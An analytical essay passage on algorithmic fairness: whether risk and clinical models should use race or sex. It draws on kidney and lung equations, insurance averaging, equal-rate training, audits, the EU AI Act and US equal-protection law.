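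In 2021, researchers published new equations that estimate kidney function without using race, and compared the estimates with direct measurements in 4,050 people. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. A positive number means the equation overestimated kidney function.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
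| 2009 equation with the race term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021 equation fitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |
| 2021 equation without race, with cystatin C added | −0.1 | +2.9 |

Deleting the race term produced the largest error for Black patients. Fitting a new equation without race spread the error over both groups, as we would expect, but left a larger difference in error between them than the old equation had. These figures do not support the view that race added nothing to the estimate. The stronger argument for removing race is that overestimating a Black patient's kidney function can delay care, while underestimating it can bring care sooner. Underestimates can also do harm, since doctors may diagnose disease in healthy people or needlessly withhold drugs that are unsafe for weak kidneys.

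Adding cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter from the blood, nearly eliminated the error for Black patients without using race. As with height on the liver waiting list, a better measurement improved the results more than choosing whether to include the group label.

The adjustment also showed no clear benefit in Brazil or England. *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required* tested it in Brazil. Among 73 people with reduced kidney function, the creatinine estimate was within 30% of the measured value for 76.7% of people without the adjustment and 72.6% with it. The sample is too small to prove that the adjustment did harm, but the results give no reason to use it in Brazil. In England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found that removing the adjustment did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black people.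 The 2021 creatinine equation was still less accurate for Black people than for white people.

### Giving back lost waiting time

The US transplant network barred race-based kidney equations in 2022 and then tried to repair the harm those equations had done. From 5 January 2023, transplant centres had to look for Black candidates whose estimated kidney function had been above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it. SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses US transplant data, explains that the network then backdated these candidates' waiting time to the date of the test behind that estimate.

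Researchers compared transplant rates before and after this change among 181,314 candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 had received extra waiting time, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*. The median gain was 1.7 years, a large part of the average three-to-five-year wait. Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the change and then levelled off, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Of those who received extra time, 7,484 got a kidney during the study.

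UNOS (2024), which has long run the transplant network, also found that a Black candidate's chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list rose by 3.2 percentage points. Deaths on the waiting list fell for Black candidates and for all other groups, so the policy may not be the cause of that decline.

Many patients got no waiting time back because the correction depended on old laboratory records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 eligible Black patients. Only 109 received extra waiting time, 104 lacked the necessary records, and nine had died.

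The transplant results are evidence of how much the race term harmed patients and how far the network could compensate them. They do not test whether the new equation measures kidney function better. After removing race from the medical formula, the network still used it openly to identify the people the formula had harmed, because only Black candidates could receive the extra time.

### Mixed results for lung tests

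Removing race from lung tests had less clear benefits. A patient breathes into a machine, and the doctor compares the volume of air with the volume predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also used race and predicted lower volumes for Black people. For example, if an older equation predicts 3.5 litres for a Black man and he breathes out 3 litres, he reaches 86% of the predicted volume, which counts as normal. If a race-neutral equation predicts 3.8 litres, he reaches only 79%, which may count as impaired.

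If undetected lung damage was more common among the apparently healthy Black people in the reference data than among others, the older approach would treat the effects of that damage as normal for every Black patient. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* summarises evidence that low lung function carries a similar risk of death whatever the patient's race, and that adjusting for race does not improve predictions of illness. In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society, which represents lung specialists, recommended race-neutral equations.

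Researchers then projected the effects of the change using data on 369,077 people. The old and new equations predicted symptoms, hospital visits and deaths about equally well, but they classified millions of Americans differently. With the new equations, one category of impairment became 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among white people. Annual disability payments could rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

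A finding of impairment can also keep people from getting jobs or surgery. Under the new equations, about 754,000 more Black adults could fail the lung standard for firefighters. In another study, surgeons were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients when they used race-neutral results. Without surgery, these patients might avoid complications or miss out on a cure.

### How to tell when inclusion helps

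A designer should first ask whether the recorded outcome is accurate. If it is, adding the attribute usually brings predictions closer to the truth, as it did for diabetes, where laboratory tests helped establish who was ill. If it isn't, adding the attribute improves predictions only when the real difference between groups is more than half the recorded one. Women with moderate scores on the federal probation tool were rearrested 15 percentage points less often than men. Even if the police are more lenient with women, adding sex improves the predictions unless leniency explains at least half of that gap. Heavier policing could plausibly explain half of a gap between Black and white defendants, particularly for drug offences.

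Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, even one too small to train a model. If this is impossible, a designer can simulate the true outcome under several plausible assumptions and check whether the same inputs work best under each one. The researchers advise particular caution with inputs that have no apparent direct connection to the risk.

The designer should then ask which way the attribute moves a group's score, and whether a high score brings help or punishment. Together, the answers determine who suffers if the model is wrong, though neither affects its accuracy. An Asian patient whose diabetes risk is overestimated gets an unnecessary test, but a Black defendant whose risk of arrest is overestimated may go to jail. If the accuracy of the outcome is in doubt, using an attribute that moves a disadvantaged group towards punishment or away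 from help should require stronger evidence than using one that does the reverse.

| Case | Effect of adding the attribute | Recorded outcome | What a high score brings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, criminal justice | Lowers risk | Arrest, possibly biased | Detention or supervision | Probably include |
| Black defendants, New York | Probably raises risk | Arrest, probably biased | Detention | Leave out |
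| Asian patients, diabetes | Raises risk | Survey with laboratory tests | Screening | Include if the benefit justifies using race |
| Black patients, kidney disease | Lowers apparent severity | Measured kidney function | Specialist care or a transplant | Leave out and add cystatin C |
| Black borrowers, online loans | Raises risk | Default, mostly accurate | Refusal or a higher price | Depends on the standard |
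| Women, Austrian job training | Raises risk of unemployment | Employment, mostly accurate | Exclusion from training | Depends on who benefits from training |

The last two rows are the hardest cases because the outcome data are reasonably accurate and the attribute still counts against a disadvantaged group. Better data would not settle them, because whether to leave the attribute out depends on what the lender or employment service is trying to achieve.

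Lung tests do not fit into one row of the table, because the same finding of impairment can qualify a veteran for compensation and keep an applicant from getting a job as a firefighter. A fire service could avoid part of the problem by testing directly whether applicants can do the work.

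## Using the attribute in training and auditing but not in the decision

A court, lender or hospital can use a sensitive attribute to fit a model or check its results and still leave it out of individual decisions. This compromise appeals to people who accept that blind models make errors but do not want race or sex to count for or against anyone. How well it works depends on what the designer uses the attribute for.

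### Averaging the attribute out

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed fitting a model with the sensitive attribute, then averaging over the attribute when making predictions. This keeps useful inputs such as postcodes and credit scores without letting them act as proxies for the attribute. Pope and Sydnor illustrated the method with data from a US programme that predicts which unemployed people will use up their benefits and refers them to services that help them find work. Researchers later used it to average race out of New York's pretrial scores.

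Let *f*(*s*, *u*) be an aware model's prediction. As explained earlier, an ideal blind model averages these predictions, weighting each group by its share of the people with the same other inputs:

blind prediction = Σ *f*(*s*, *u*) × P(*s* | *u*), summing over the groups *s*.

The alternative weights each group by its share of the whole population:

averaged prediction = Σ *f*(*s*, *u*) × P(*s*).

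In *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) explain that this averaging works with any kind of model. They point out that the blind prediction involves implicitly inferring the attribute, because P(*s* | *u*) changes with a person's other inputs. The averaged prediction avoids this because P(*s*) is the same for everyone.

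Suppose half of a state's unemployed workers are over 50. Of these older workers, 80% spent at least ten years in their last job, compared with 20% of the younger ones. Long service raises anyone's chance of using up their benefits by 10 percentage points, and being over 50 raises it by 20.

| Years in last job | Older workers' risk | Younger workers' risk | Blind prediction | Averaged prediction |
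|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more | 60% | 40% | 56% | 50% |
| Fewer than ten | 50% | 30% | 34% | 40% |

The blind model adds 22 points for long service, and the averaged model adds the correct 10. But neither model is calibrated within age groups, and averaging makes calibration worse. The true rate for older workers is 58%, but the blind model predicts 51.6% on average and the averaged model 48%. For younger workers the true rate is 32%, and the average predictions are 38.4% and 42%, respectively.

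The blind model does better on this test because it uses long service as a proxy for age, which moves its predictions part of the way towards each group's true risk. But it understates the risk by four points for older workers with long service and by 16 points for older workers without it, whereas averaging understates the risk by ten points for both groups. A designer who averages gives up some accuracy so that nobody's prediction depends on how closely they resemble a typical member of their age group.

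Lindholm and colleagues found a similar conflict in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022). They constructed an insurance example in which prices avoid proxy discrimination but fail the three most popular tests of fairness between groups, one of which is close to calibration.

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that averaging changes nothing if the attribute does not affect the outcome among people with the same other inputs. Averaging also changes nothing if the attribute is unrelated to the other inputs, and it can then leave a serious error in place. In the earlier example of false arrests, half the defendants with any given number of arrests were Black, so the averaged predictions are identical to the blind ones and still give too much weight to a Black defendant's arrests.

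Even when averaging makes a difference, the difference can be small. In the simulations with New York's pretrial data, if courts release half of all defendants, Black defendants make up 63.6% of those released under an aware model, 69.5% under a blind model and 70.4% under averaging. Most of the increase comes from not using each defendant's race, and less than one percentage point comes from removing proxy effects.

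In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) studied bail decisions in New York. They identified and removed racial differences in the inputs of defendants who would behave the same way if released. Nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done, so the researchers estimated this from the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release more people than others. Their algorithms eliminated discrimination by this definition and also made more accurate predictions.

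### Training a blind model to equalise results

Disparate learning processes, as described earlier, use the attribute only in training, usually to shrink the gap between groups' decision rates. For example, an employer can choose the model that minimises

prediction error + λ × (men's selection rate − women's selection rate)²,

where a larger λ puts more weight on equal rates. Because the finished model is blind, it can close the gap only by changing how it treats applicants' other features.

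Lipton and colleagues showed how this can go wrong in a simulation of 2,000 job applicants in which an employer hired purely on experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women five, so the employer hired men far more often. The data also recorded hair length, which played no part in hiring, though women tended to have longer hair. An ordinary model relied on experience and was 96% accurate, but it selected women at 26% of the rate for men.

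After training for equal rates, the blind model selected men and women about equally often, and its accuracy fell to 74%. It evened out the rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience, whom the employer would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men with too little experience.

Few employers would knowingly use hair length, but other inputs can have the same effect. Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost equal rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. On the test data, training the model to admit men and women at equal rates turned 43 of its acceptances into rejections, including those of five women whose other features were more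 typical of men.

Separate thresholds for men and women avoid this problem. An employer could select the same share of each sex as any blind model does by ranking men and women separately and taking those most likely to succeed. Lipton and colleagues prove that this is at least as accurate as the blind model. In the admissions data, the blind method could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate thresholds raised it to almost 100% while reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

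However, separate thresholds use the attribute in the decision. Since 1991, US law has banned employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes, even as affirmative action. An employer that wants equal rates may therefore prefer the blind method despite its arbitrary effects on individuals. Lipton and colleagues warn that this method also gives designers a reason to add inputs that reveal sex but are unrelated to ability, because these make the rates easier to equalise.

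### Whether such models are really blind

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), tested what neural networks do when trained for equal rates, using celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", "young" and "attractive". A neural network turns a photograph into a list of numbers and bases its decision on that list. The researchers checked how accurately they could recover a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from the list.

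Pushing a network harder towards equal rates generally made the attribute easier to recover. The relationship was positive in 71 of 72 combinations of label and attribute. For a network predicting "attractive", the accuracy of recovering gender rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

The researchers then built a network that explicitly used gender. One output predicted the label, another predicted the person's gender, and the network adjusted the label output according to the gender prediction. Its decisions matched those of the supposedly blind network about as closely as two such blind networks trained from different random starting points matched each other.

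Lohaus and colleagues used this to estimate how decisions would change if the network classified someone as the other gender. For the networks with the most equal rates, up to about 30% of decisions changed, compared with roughly 7% from retraining alone. The researchers conclude that these networks treat people differently by gender and would probably be unlawful in many US settings. They want the law to change so that designers can use such methods to reduce disparate impact.

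Photographs are an extreme case because they usually make gender easy to infer. In Lipton's admissions data, the other inputs predicted gender only slightly better than chance, so a model that wasn't given gender could not imitate separate thresholds for each gender nearly as well. Lohaus and colleagues also found cases where training for equal rates changed few decisions, and where they could not tell whether the network was treating people differently. They do not claim that every such method treats people differently.

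### When equal rates leave both groups worse off

A designer can also close a gap by selecting fewer people from both groups, which critics call levelling down. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, worked out when this happens, assuming the designer always picks the most accurate model that keeps the gap within a set limit.

If the model can use the attribute, tightening the limit never lowers the selection rate of the group that started with the lower rate, and never raises the other group's rate. If the model is blind to it, both rates can fall, both can rise, or they can move towards each other.

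Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a course. The college normally accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of finishing, and men and women with the same qualification are equally likely to finish.

| Qualification | Men | Women | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 52% |
| B | 30 | 30 | 90% |
| C | 10 | 50 | 10% |

The college accepts everyone with qualification A or B, which is 90% of the men and 50% of the women. If it has to equalise these rates without using sex, the most accurate option is to reject everyone with qualification A. It then accepts 30% of each sex, so the women are worse off than before. Accepting everyone with qualification C would also equalise the rates, but would admit many people who are unlikely to finish.

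A college that could use sex would instead reject 40 of the 60 men with qualification A and leave its decisions about women unchanged. It would accept 50% of each sex and make fewer mistakes. Yang and colleagues call the 20 women with qualification A "masked" candidates, because their features are more typical of the other group. Lipton's short-haired women are masked in the same way.

If the applicants closest to the threshold are mostly women just below it, the smallest change is to accept everyone with their level of qualification, including men, so the acceptance rates for both women and men rise.

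A higher selection rate is not always a benefit. Yang and colleagues show that when an aware model accepts more people from the disadvantaged group, the success rate among those it accepts tends to fall. In lending, this can mean more defaults and damaged credit records. Their results are theoretical, so they do not establish how often blind models level down in practice.

### Why an audit needs group data

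The example of the thousand defendants showed that a model can look well calibrated overall while misjudging both men and women. Suppose a lender predicts a 10% risk of default for each of 1,000 borrowers, half of them women, and 100 default. If the lender does not know which borrowers are women, it can tell only that the women's default rate is between 0%, if all the defaulters are men, and 20%, if all are women. Similarly, a hospital that does not record race cannot check whether a score that predicts disease is well calibrated for each race.

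The lender could ask a random sample of borrowers for their sex, but the sample would have to be large. If the true default rates are 8% for women and 12% for men, a sample of 400 women and 400 men gives a margin of error of about four points on the difference, which is as large as the difference itself. With 2,000 of each, the margin falls to about two points. Small minority groups are therefore especially hard to audit.

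In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Andrus and Villeneuve explain why many companies lack demographic data. Legal teams usually advise against collecting it unless the law requires it. A company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it may also expose itself to lawsuits. As a result, companies often release a system, learn from individual complaints that it discriminates, and then hurriedly redesign it.

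Missing data can hide problems in public health as well as in companies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local records often left it out. Andrus and Villeneuve write that this largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were until the data improved.

Auditors can infer group membership instead, as the lending audit did from names and addresses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) tested the approach on mortgage data, using only location to infer race. It found that assigning people to a group once their estimated probability of belonging to it passes a cut-off can overstate or understate the gap, and that the result depends on the cut-off.

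### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Group data also let a designer choose among models that are about equally accurate. The designer trains a large number of blind models with different inputs and settings, discards any whose accuracy on new cases falls too far below the best, and then uses the group data to find which of the rest has the smallest disparity. This disparity could be a gap in decision rates or in calibration, and a model that narrows one gap can widen the other.

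The designer should retest the chosen model on fresh data, because its small measured gap may be partly luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, but each measurement is typically off by one point. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about 7.5 points. The designer should also check which inputs produced the improvement. Choosing a model by its disparity is a mild form of training for equal rates, so the search could select a model that favours a trait correlated with the sensitive attribute, such as long hair.

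People disagree about who should search for less discriminatory alternatives. Some want to require developers to do it, but *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* argues that plaintiffs are in the best position to produce them, provided they can get data for testing. That condition is hard to meet, because a plaintiff would need the inputs, the outcomes and some record of group membership, which the defendant may never have collected.

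### The case against collecting the data

Collecting sensitive attributes for an audit creates a record that someone can use to discriminate. Andrus and Villeneuve note that direct discrimination is hard to prove in individual cases, especially when an algorithm makes the decision, so laws against it offer limited protection. They also warn that organisations may use the data in ways people did not expect, and that collecting it in the name of fairness can expand surveillance.

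Misclassification is another risk. Asking people directly probably gives the most accurate answers, but many will not reply, and those who do may not be representative. Employees can assign categories from photographs or text, but they will make mistakes, and some attributes, such as sexuality, are not visible in a photograph. Software can infer categories cheaply, but people may not know they are being categorized. Andrus and Villeneuve mention the risk of a public backlash like the one Facebook faced for inferring its users' "ethnic affinity".

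Andrus and Villeneuve object that even when people answer accurately, a single entry for race or gender on a form reduces a complex social position to a fixed personal trait. People may also lose the power to decide what counts as unfair treatment of their group. The two researchers do not rule out collecting such data, but they want organisations to settle these questions first, and they consider methods that protect privacy and give the people concerned a say in how the data are used.

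Some methods need less data on the sensitive attribute. Lindholm and colleagues developed a neural network that can average out an attribute even if the insurer knows it for only some customers. On artificial data, it did much better than a model trained only on customers with complete records.

A survey can also hide individual answers and still reveal group totals. Suppose each customer's device reports their true group 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time, at random. If 38% of the reports name a particular group, its true share *q* satisfies

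0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.38,

so *q* is 30%. No single report reveals for certain who belongs to the group. The cost is precision, because the added errors mean that an audit needs more people to detect the same gap.

### Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes auditing for some attributes especially difficult because it restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company faces fewer obstacles when checking whether its model is calibrated for women.

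Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates an exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. These companies may use special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

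These conditions address many of the privacy concerns, but they make audits harder. A provider that deletes the data after correcting a model may have to collect it again to check whether the correction still works a year later. The ban on sharing makes it hard for outside researchers to verify the results. The article also does not require anyone to disclose their ethnicity or religion, so a provider may still have too few answers for a reliable audit.

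In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" and extend the exception to other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. This would matter to a bank that buys its credit model from another company, because the original exception covers only the model's developer, while often only the bank knows which borrowers repaid.

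## Whether it is wrong in itself to classify people by group

Many people who accept audits by race or sex would still object to a model that uses either one to decide someone's case. Some expect the model to make worse decisions, which the case studies can test. Others think that sorting people by race or sex is unfair even when it improves decisions. For them, fairness by definition requires withholding the attribute.

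In Broward County, women who scored seven on COMPAS reoffended about as often as men who scored five. Someone who objects to classifying people by group can accept those figures and still reject a rule that subtracts two points from women's scores. Calling the adjusted rule fairer requires a moral premise, such as that a court should treat people who pose equal risks alike. The claim that withholding sensitive attributes is "not necessary" for fairness therefore rests partly on data and partly on such a premise.

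In *Just Machines*, Castro considers a ban on classifying people by group much less plausible than other measures of fairness, because models can discriminate through proxies and because ignoring sex leads courts to overestimate women's risk. The first reason shows only that withholding sensitive attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination. The second assumes that results matter to fairness, which is the point in dispute. Castro defines "fair" as, roughly, free of wrongful bias against protected groups. This leaves open whether classifying people by group is wrong in itself, so neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to the definition.

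The objection to classifying people by group is more plausible as one requirement of fairness than as a full account of it. If avoiding classification were enough, a literacy test designed to stop Black people from voting would be fair as long as it didn't mention race. Most opponents of classification condemn such tests, so they must think other things can also make a rule unfair. That position is consistent, but they still need to explain what is wrong with classification itself.

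### Treating people as individuals

The most common explanation of why classifying people by group would be wrong in itself is that it fails to treat them as individuals. The US Supreme Court has often said that the government must treat citizens as individuals, but Eidelson finds in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* that the Court has said almost nothing about what this means. The argument matters because, unlike arguments about social division, it identifies a wrong to the person classified rather than a harm to society.

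Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, shows that judging people by a group they belong to is not always wrong. A five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store sees someone in a uniform and expects help. She judges a stranger by apparent group membership but does nothing wrong. The simplest reading of treating people as individuals, that we should never judge them by group, therefore condemns too much. Beeghly examines two definitions that avoid this problem.

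The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that we treat someone as an individual if and only if we take account of all the relevant information reasonably available to us, including statistics. By this definition, a court that knows a defendant's sex, and knows that sex helps predict rearrest, fails to treat her as an individual if it relies on a model that ignores her sex.

Beeghly objects that this definition of treating people as individuals excuses those who lack information. In her example, a man raised in a closed sect sees gay protesters from a bus and silently applies a vile stereotype to them. If he could not reasonably have known better, he has treated them as individuals under the definition, yet he has still stereotyped them wrongfully. Similarly, a court that uses all its arrest records, but cannot know that the police made many false arrests, meets the definition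 and still treats some defendants badly.

The second definition comes from Eidelson's *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). It concerns autonomy, the capacity to shape one's own life. Anyone who judges a person must give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how that person has used this capacity, and must not disparage their ability to choose. A court would break the first condition if it detained a man because of his race and ignored his 20 years without an arrest, and the second if it assumed his biology compelled him to commit crimes. It could consider both his record and his race without breaking either condition.

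Eidelson concludes that respect for individuals can require us to consider more facts about a person, but never requires us to ignore true and relevant ones. Sometimes we need to know a person's race to interpret their choices correctly. In the earlier example where half of all arrests of Black residents were false, a Black defendant with four arrests had committed two offences on average. A court that doesn't know his race and treats the arrests as evidence of four offences misjudges what he has done.

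But adding race gives him only an average correction. A Black defendant who committed all four offences gets the same discount as one who committed none. If the court could find out which arrests were false, it would judge both defendants more accurately and would not need to use race.

Eidelson's definition is also very permissive. Suppose an accurate model considers everything defendants have done and then adds ten points to every Black defendant's risk score. This model would still satisfy the definition. Many people would feel that the defendants still have a complaint. If they do, it must rest on something other than a failure to treat them as individuals.

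### Whether a blind score is more individual

Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, describes an ambitious young woman whose employer hesitates to promote her because other women of her age often leave for family reasons. Removing sex from the employer's model would not fully answer her complaint, because the employer would still be judging her by what other people with her age, degree and job history did. Hinsch writes in another paper that statistical discrimination is inherent in the way such models operate. If a court detains a 22-year-old with two arrests because the police rearrested 30% of similar people, it is detaining him for what a minority of other people like him did.

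A defender of blind models could reply that it is worse to judge people by traits they did not choose, such as race or sex, than by things they chose to do, such as committing offences. This is a better argument than the appeal to individuality, but it also rules out judging people by age, which nobody chooses. The federal PATTERN tool gives men under 26 almost as many points for their age as for the most serious criminal history.

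The defender could instead reply that American governments used race for centuries to keep one group below another, and have not used being 22 in that way. This reply has force, but it changes the objection from one about generalising about people to one about what racial classification means in a particular society.

### What a racial category expresses

In *Miller v. Johnson* (1995), a case about drawing voting districts by race, the Supreme Court condemned the "offensive and demeaning assumption" that voters of the same race think alike. Eidelson points out that this assumption might be disrespectful in itself or by convention, like a rude gesture. He doubts that racial classification is always disrespectful in itself, but accepts that such conventions might justify limits on it. In that case, he argues, judges should enforce the limits with regret and avoid strengthening the conventions.

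In medicine, classification may also encourage the belief that race is biological. The old race term in kidney tests, for example, suggested that Black people's bodies work differently. A doctor who often sees race in formulas may stop looking for other causes of disease, such as poor housing or missed screening.

Supporters of aware models can answer that a race term does not have to describe biology. In the study of colorectal cancer, the term partly made up for poorer records of Black patients' family histories. But patients cannot tell this from a form that asks whether they are Black, so someone has to explain it to them.

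Stigma is also a harm that we can weigh against the benefit. It could easily outweigh the small average gain from using race in diabetes screening, but keeping low-risk women out of jail is a much larger benefit. A term that lowers women's risk scores also hardly demeans women, though men may feel that it demeans them.

### The danger of misuse

During the Second World War, the Supreme Court upheld curfews and forced relocation for Japanese Americans as necessary to prevent sabotage and espionage. Nyarko and colleagues cite these rulings as early uses of strict scrutiny, which is supposed to allow racial classification only for compelling reasons. The Court did not repudiate the relocation ruling until 2018. A test that depends on officials' claims of necessity can fail when people most need its protection. On a smaller scale, a county that adds race to a risk score to correct for false arrests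 could later use it to raise Black defendants' scores.

Nyarko and colleagues accept that allowing aware models could enable deliberate discrimination. They suggest making blind models the default and requiring strong evidence for any exception. The wartime rulings are a reason to doubt that a high standard will always hold. A flat ban is easier to enforce, because an auditor can change the race on a file and see whether the score changes.

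But a flat ban does not stop a determined official from discriminating by using neighbourhood as a proxy, and it may make the discrimination harder to see. The argument from misuse is therefore strongest where officials are untrustworthy and good proxies are scarce.

### Using race for accuracy or to set different standards

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that US constitutional law should distinguish between two uses of race. A court is not allowed to label white defendants high risk at a score of six and Black defendants high risk at a score of eight. But it might be allowed to use race to decide which other facts to consider. If unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants, the model could count it only for white defendants.

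Hellman compares this with two practices that lower courts have allowed. In 2000, a federal court in Texas upheld the census question on race, reasoning that collecting information differs from acting on it. Another federal court allowed police in Oneonta, New York, to seek out Black residents after a victim described the attacker as Black. In Hellman's view, the police were generalising about how reliable witnesses are, not about Black people. Similarly, the housing rule generalises about what housing predicts for people of a given race, and race affects the score only indirectly. Hellman acknowledges that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either practice and that the case law may not follow any coherent principle.

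Hellman's two uses are harder to separate than the housing example suggests. Subtracting two points from women's COMPAS scores and detaining everyone at seven gives the same decisions as leaving the scores alone and detaining men at seven and women at nine. Whether two cut-offs set different standards depends on the risk each score represents. If a Black defendant's eight represents the same risk as a white defendant's six, the rule she thinks unlawful applies the same risk limit to everyone.

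Using group membership to correct a score, so that the same score corresponds to the same risk for everyone, is different from detaining one group at a lower risk than another. Someone who objects to all classification by group will reject both, but only the second holds people to different standards.

### When accuracy hurts the disadvantaged group

Hellman's examples mostly involve corrections that would help minorities. The loan audit is a harder case, because adding race made the model more accurate but would have led to more refusals for Black applicants. Federal law bars lenders from using race in this way, so the question is only a moral one.

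Suppose borrowers with a clean record have an 8% risk of default, whatever their race. A missed payment raises the risk to 13% for white borrowers and 18% for Black borrowers, whose relatives have less money to help them. A fifth of borrowers with a missed payment are Black, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%.

| Borrower with a missed payment | Blind model | Aware model |
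|---|---|---|
| White | 14%, approved | 13%, approved |
| Black | 14%, approved | 18%, refused |

The aware model uses race only to decide how much weight to give a missed payment, and the lender applies the same threshold to everyone. Yet the lender refuses a Black applicant and approves a white applicant with an identical file, an effect that is hard to call indirect. The model also relies on a claim about how Black people with a missed payment tend to behave, which looks very much like a generalisation about race.

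Hellman's argument also gives a reason to object, because she thinks decision-makers should hesitate to "compound" an earlier injustice. In her example, a parole board keeps a man in prison because he was abused as a child and victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend. The prediction may be correct, but the board is treating him worse because someone else wronged him. If Black borrowers' relatives have less money because of past discrimination, a lender that accurately prices the resulting risk does something similar.

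This principle applies whether or not a model classifies people by group. It counts equally against a model that uses education but not race, if Black applicants left school early because their schools were worse. It is also a reason for caution rather than a ban, so a lender would have to weigh it against the cost of bad loans.

A lender that followed the antisubordination principle might use race when it lowers Black applicants' predicted risk and ignore it when it raises that risk. Antisubordination could justify this policy, but accuracy could not, because the lender would decide whether to use race based on whom it helps. Hellman says that the use of race she endorses makes predictions for each group as accurate as possible and does not favour minorities. Anyone who defends models that use race because they are more accurate needs another principle to reject them when that accuracy harms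 minorities.

### College admissions and public bodies' models

The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws, and lawyers have read both anticlassification and antisubordination into that guarantee. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended legal segregation in public schools, both principles supported the same result. They conflict when a public university gives applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 extra points out of 100, because the policy classifies people by race to help a disadvantaged group. The Supreme Court struck down such a policy in 2003 but still allowed universities to consider race as part of an individual assessment.

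In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court largely ended that permission by holding that the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina failed strict scrutiny. Troutman Pepper (2023), a law firm, explains that the Court no longer counts student diversity as a compelling interest, because courts cannot meaningfully measure it. The Court also objected that the programmes used race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no clear end point. According to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Holds That Considering Race in College Admissions Violates the Equal* (2023), universities may not use race even as a "tip" in an applicant's favour, but they may consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives.

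The Court restricted how universities use race but did not bar them from knowing it, which leaves room for audits. The Regulatory Review reports that Students for Fair Admissions, the organisation that sued, had asked for an order to stop admissions staff from learning any applicant's race. Feingold (2024) notes that the ruling did not require this.

If a court or public hospital used a model that takes race as an input, that use of race would probably have to pass strict scrutiny too. The court or hospital could at least measure the gain in accuracy, which is easier than measuring the benefits of diversity. But a model that raised Black defendants' risk scores would be using race against them. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, adds that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let statistics about groups justify otherwise illegal discrimination against individuals. She thinks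 courts and lawyers largely ignore this principle, for instance by tolerating medical formulas that make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with the same symptoms.

The ruling also weakens one defence of aware models. In 2020, Nyarko and colleagues described affirmative action in universities as the most relevant race-conscious practice to have survived strict scrutiny, and cited arguments that it could justify using race in algorithms. That precedent now offers little support. Hellman's argument that some uses of race do not trigger strict scrutiny could still hold, but the Supreme Court has never endorsed it. The ruling does not settle how courts should treat models that use sex, which face a milder test, and *Loomis* left open their status under the Equal Protection Clause.

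Public bodies may face legal risk even when they use race only to choose between models. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court sided with the firefighters who would have been promoted. Some scholars conclude that the ruling bars employers from revising an algorithm because of its racial impact. Hellman disagrees, arguing that New Haven took an opportunity from identifiable people who had studied for the test, which a designer who revises a model before using it does not do.

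### What people think of blind risk scores

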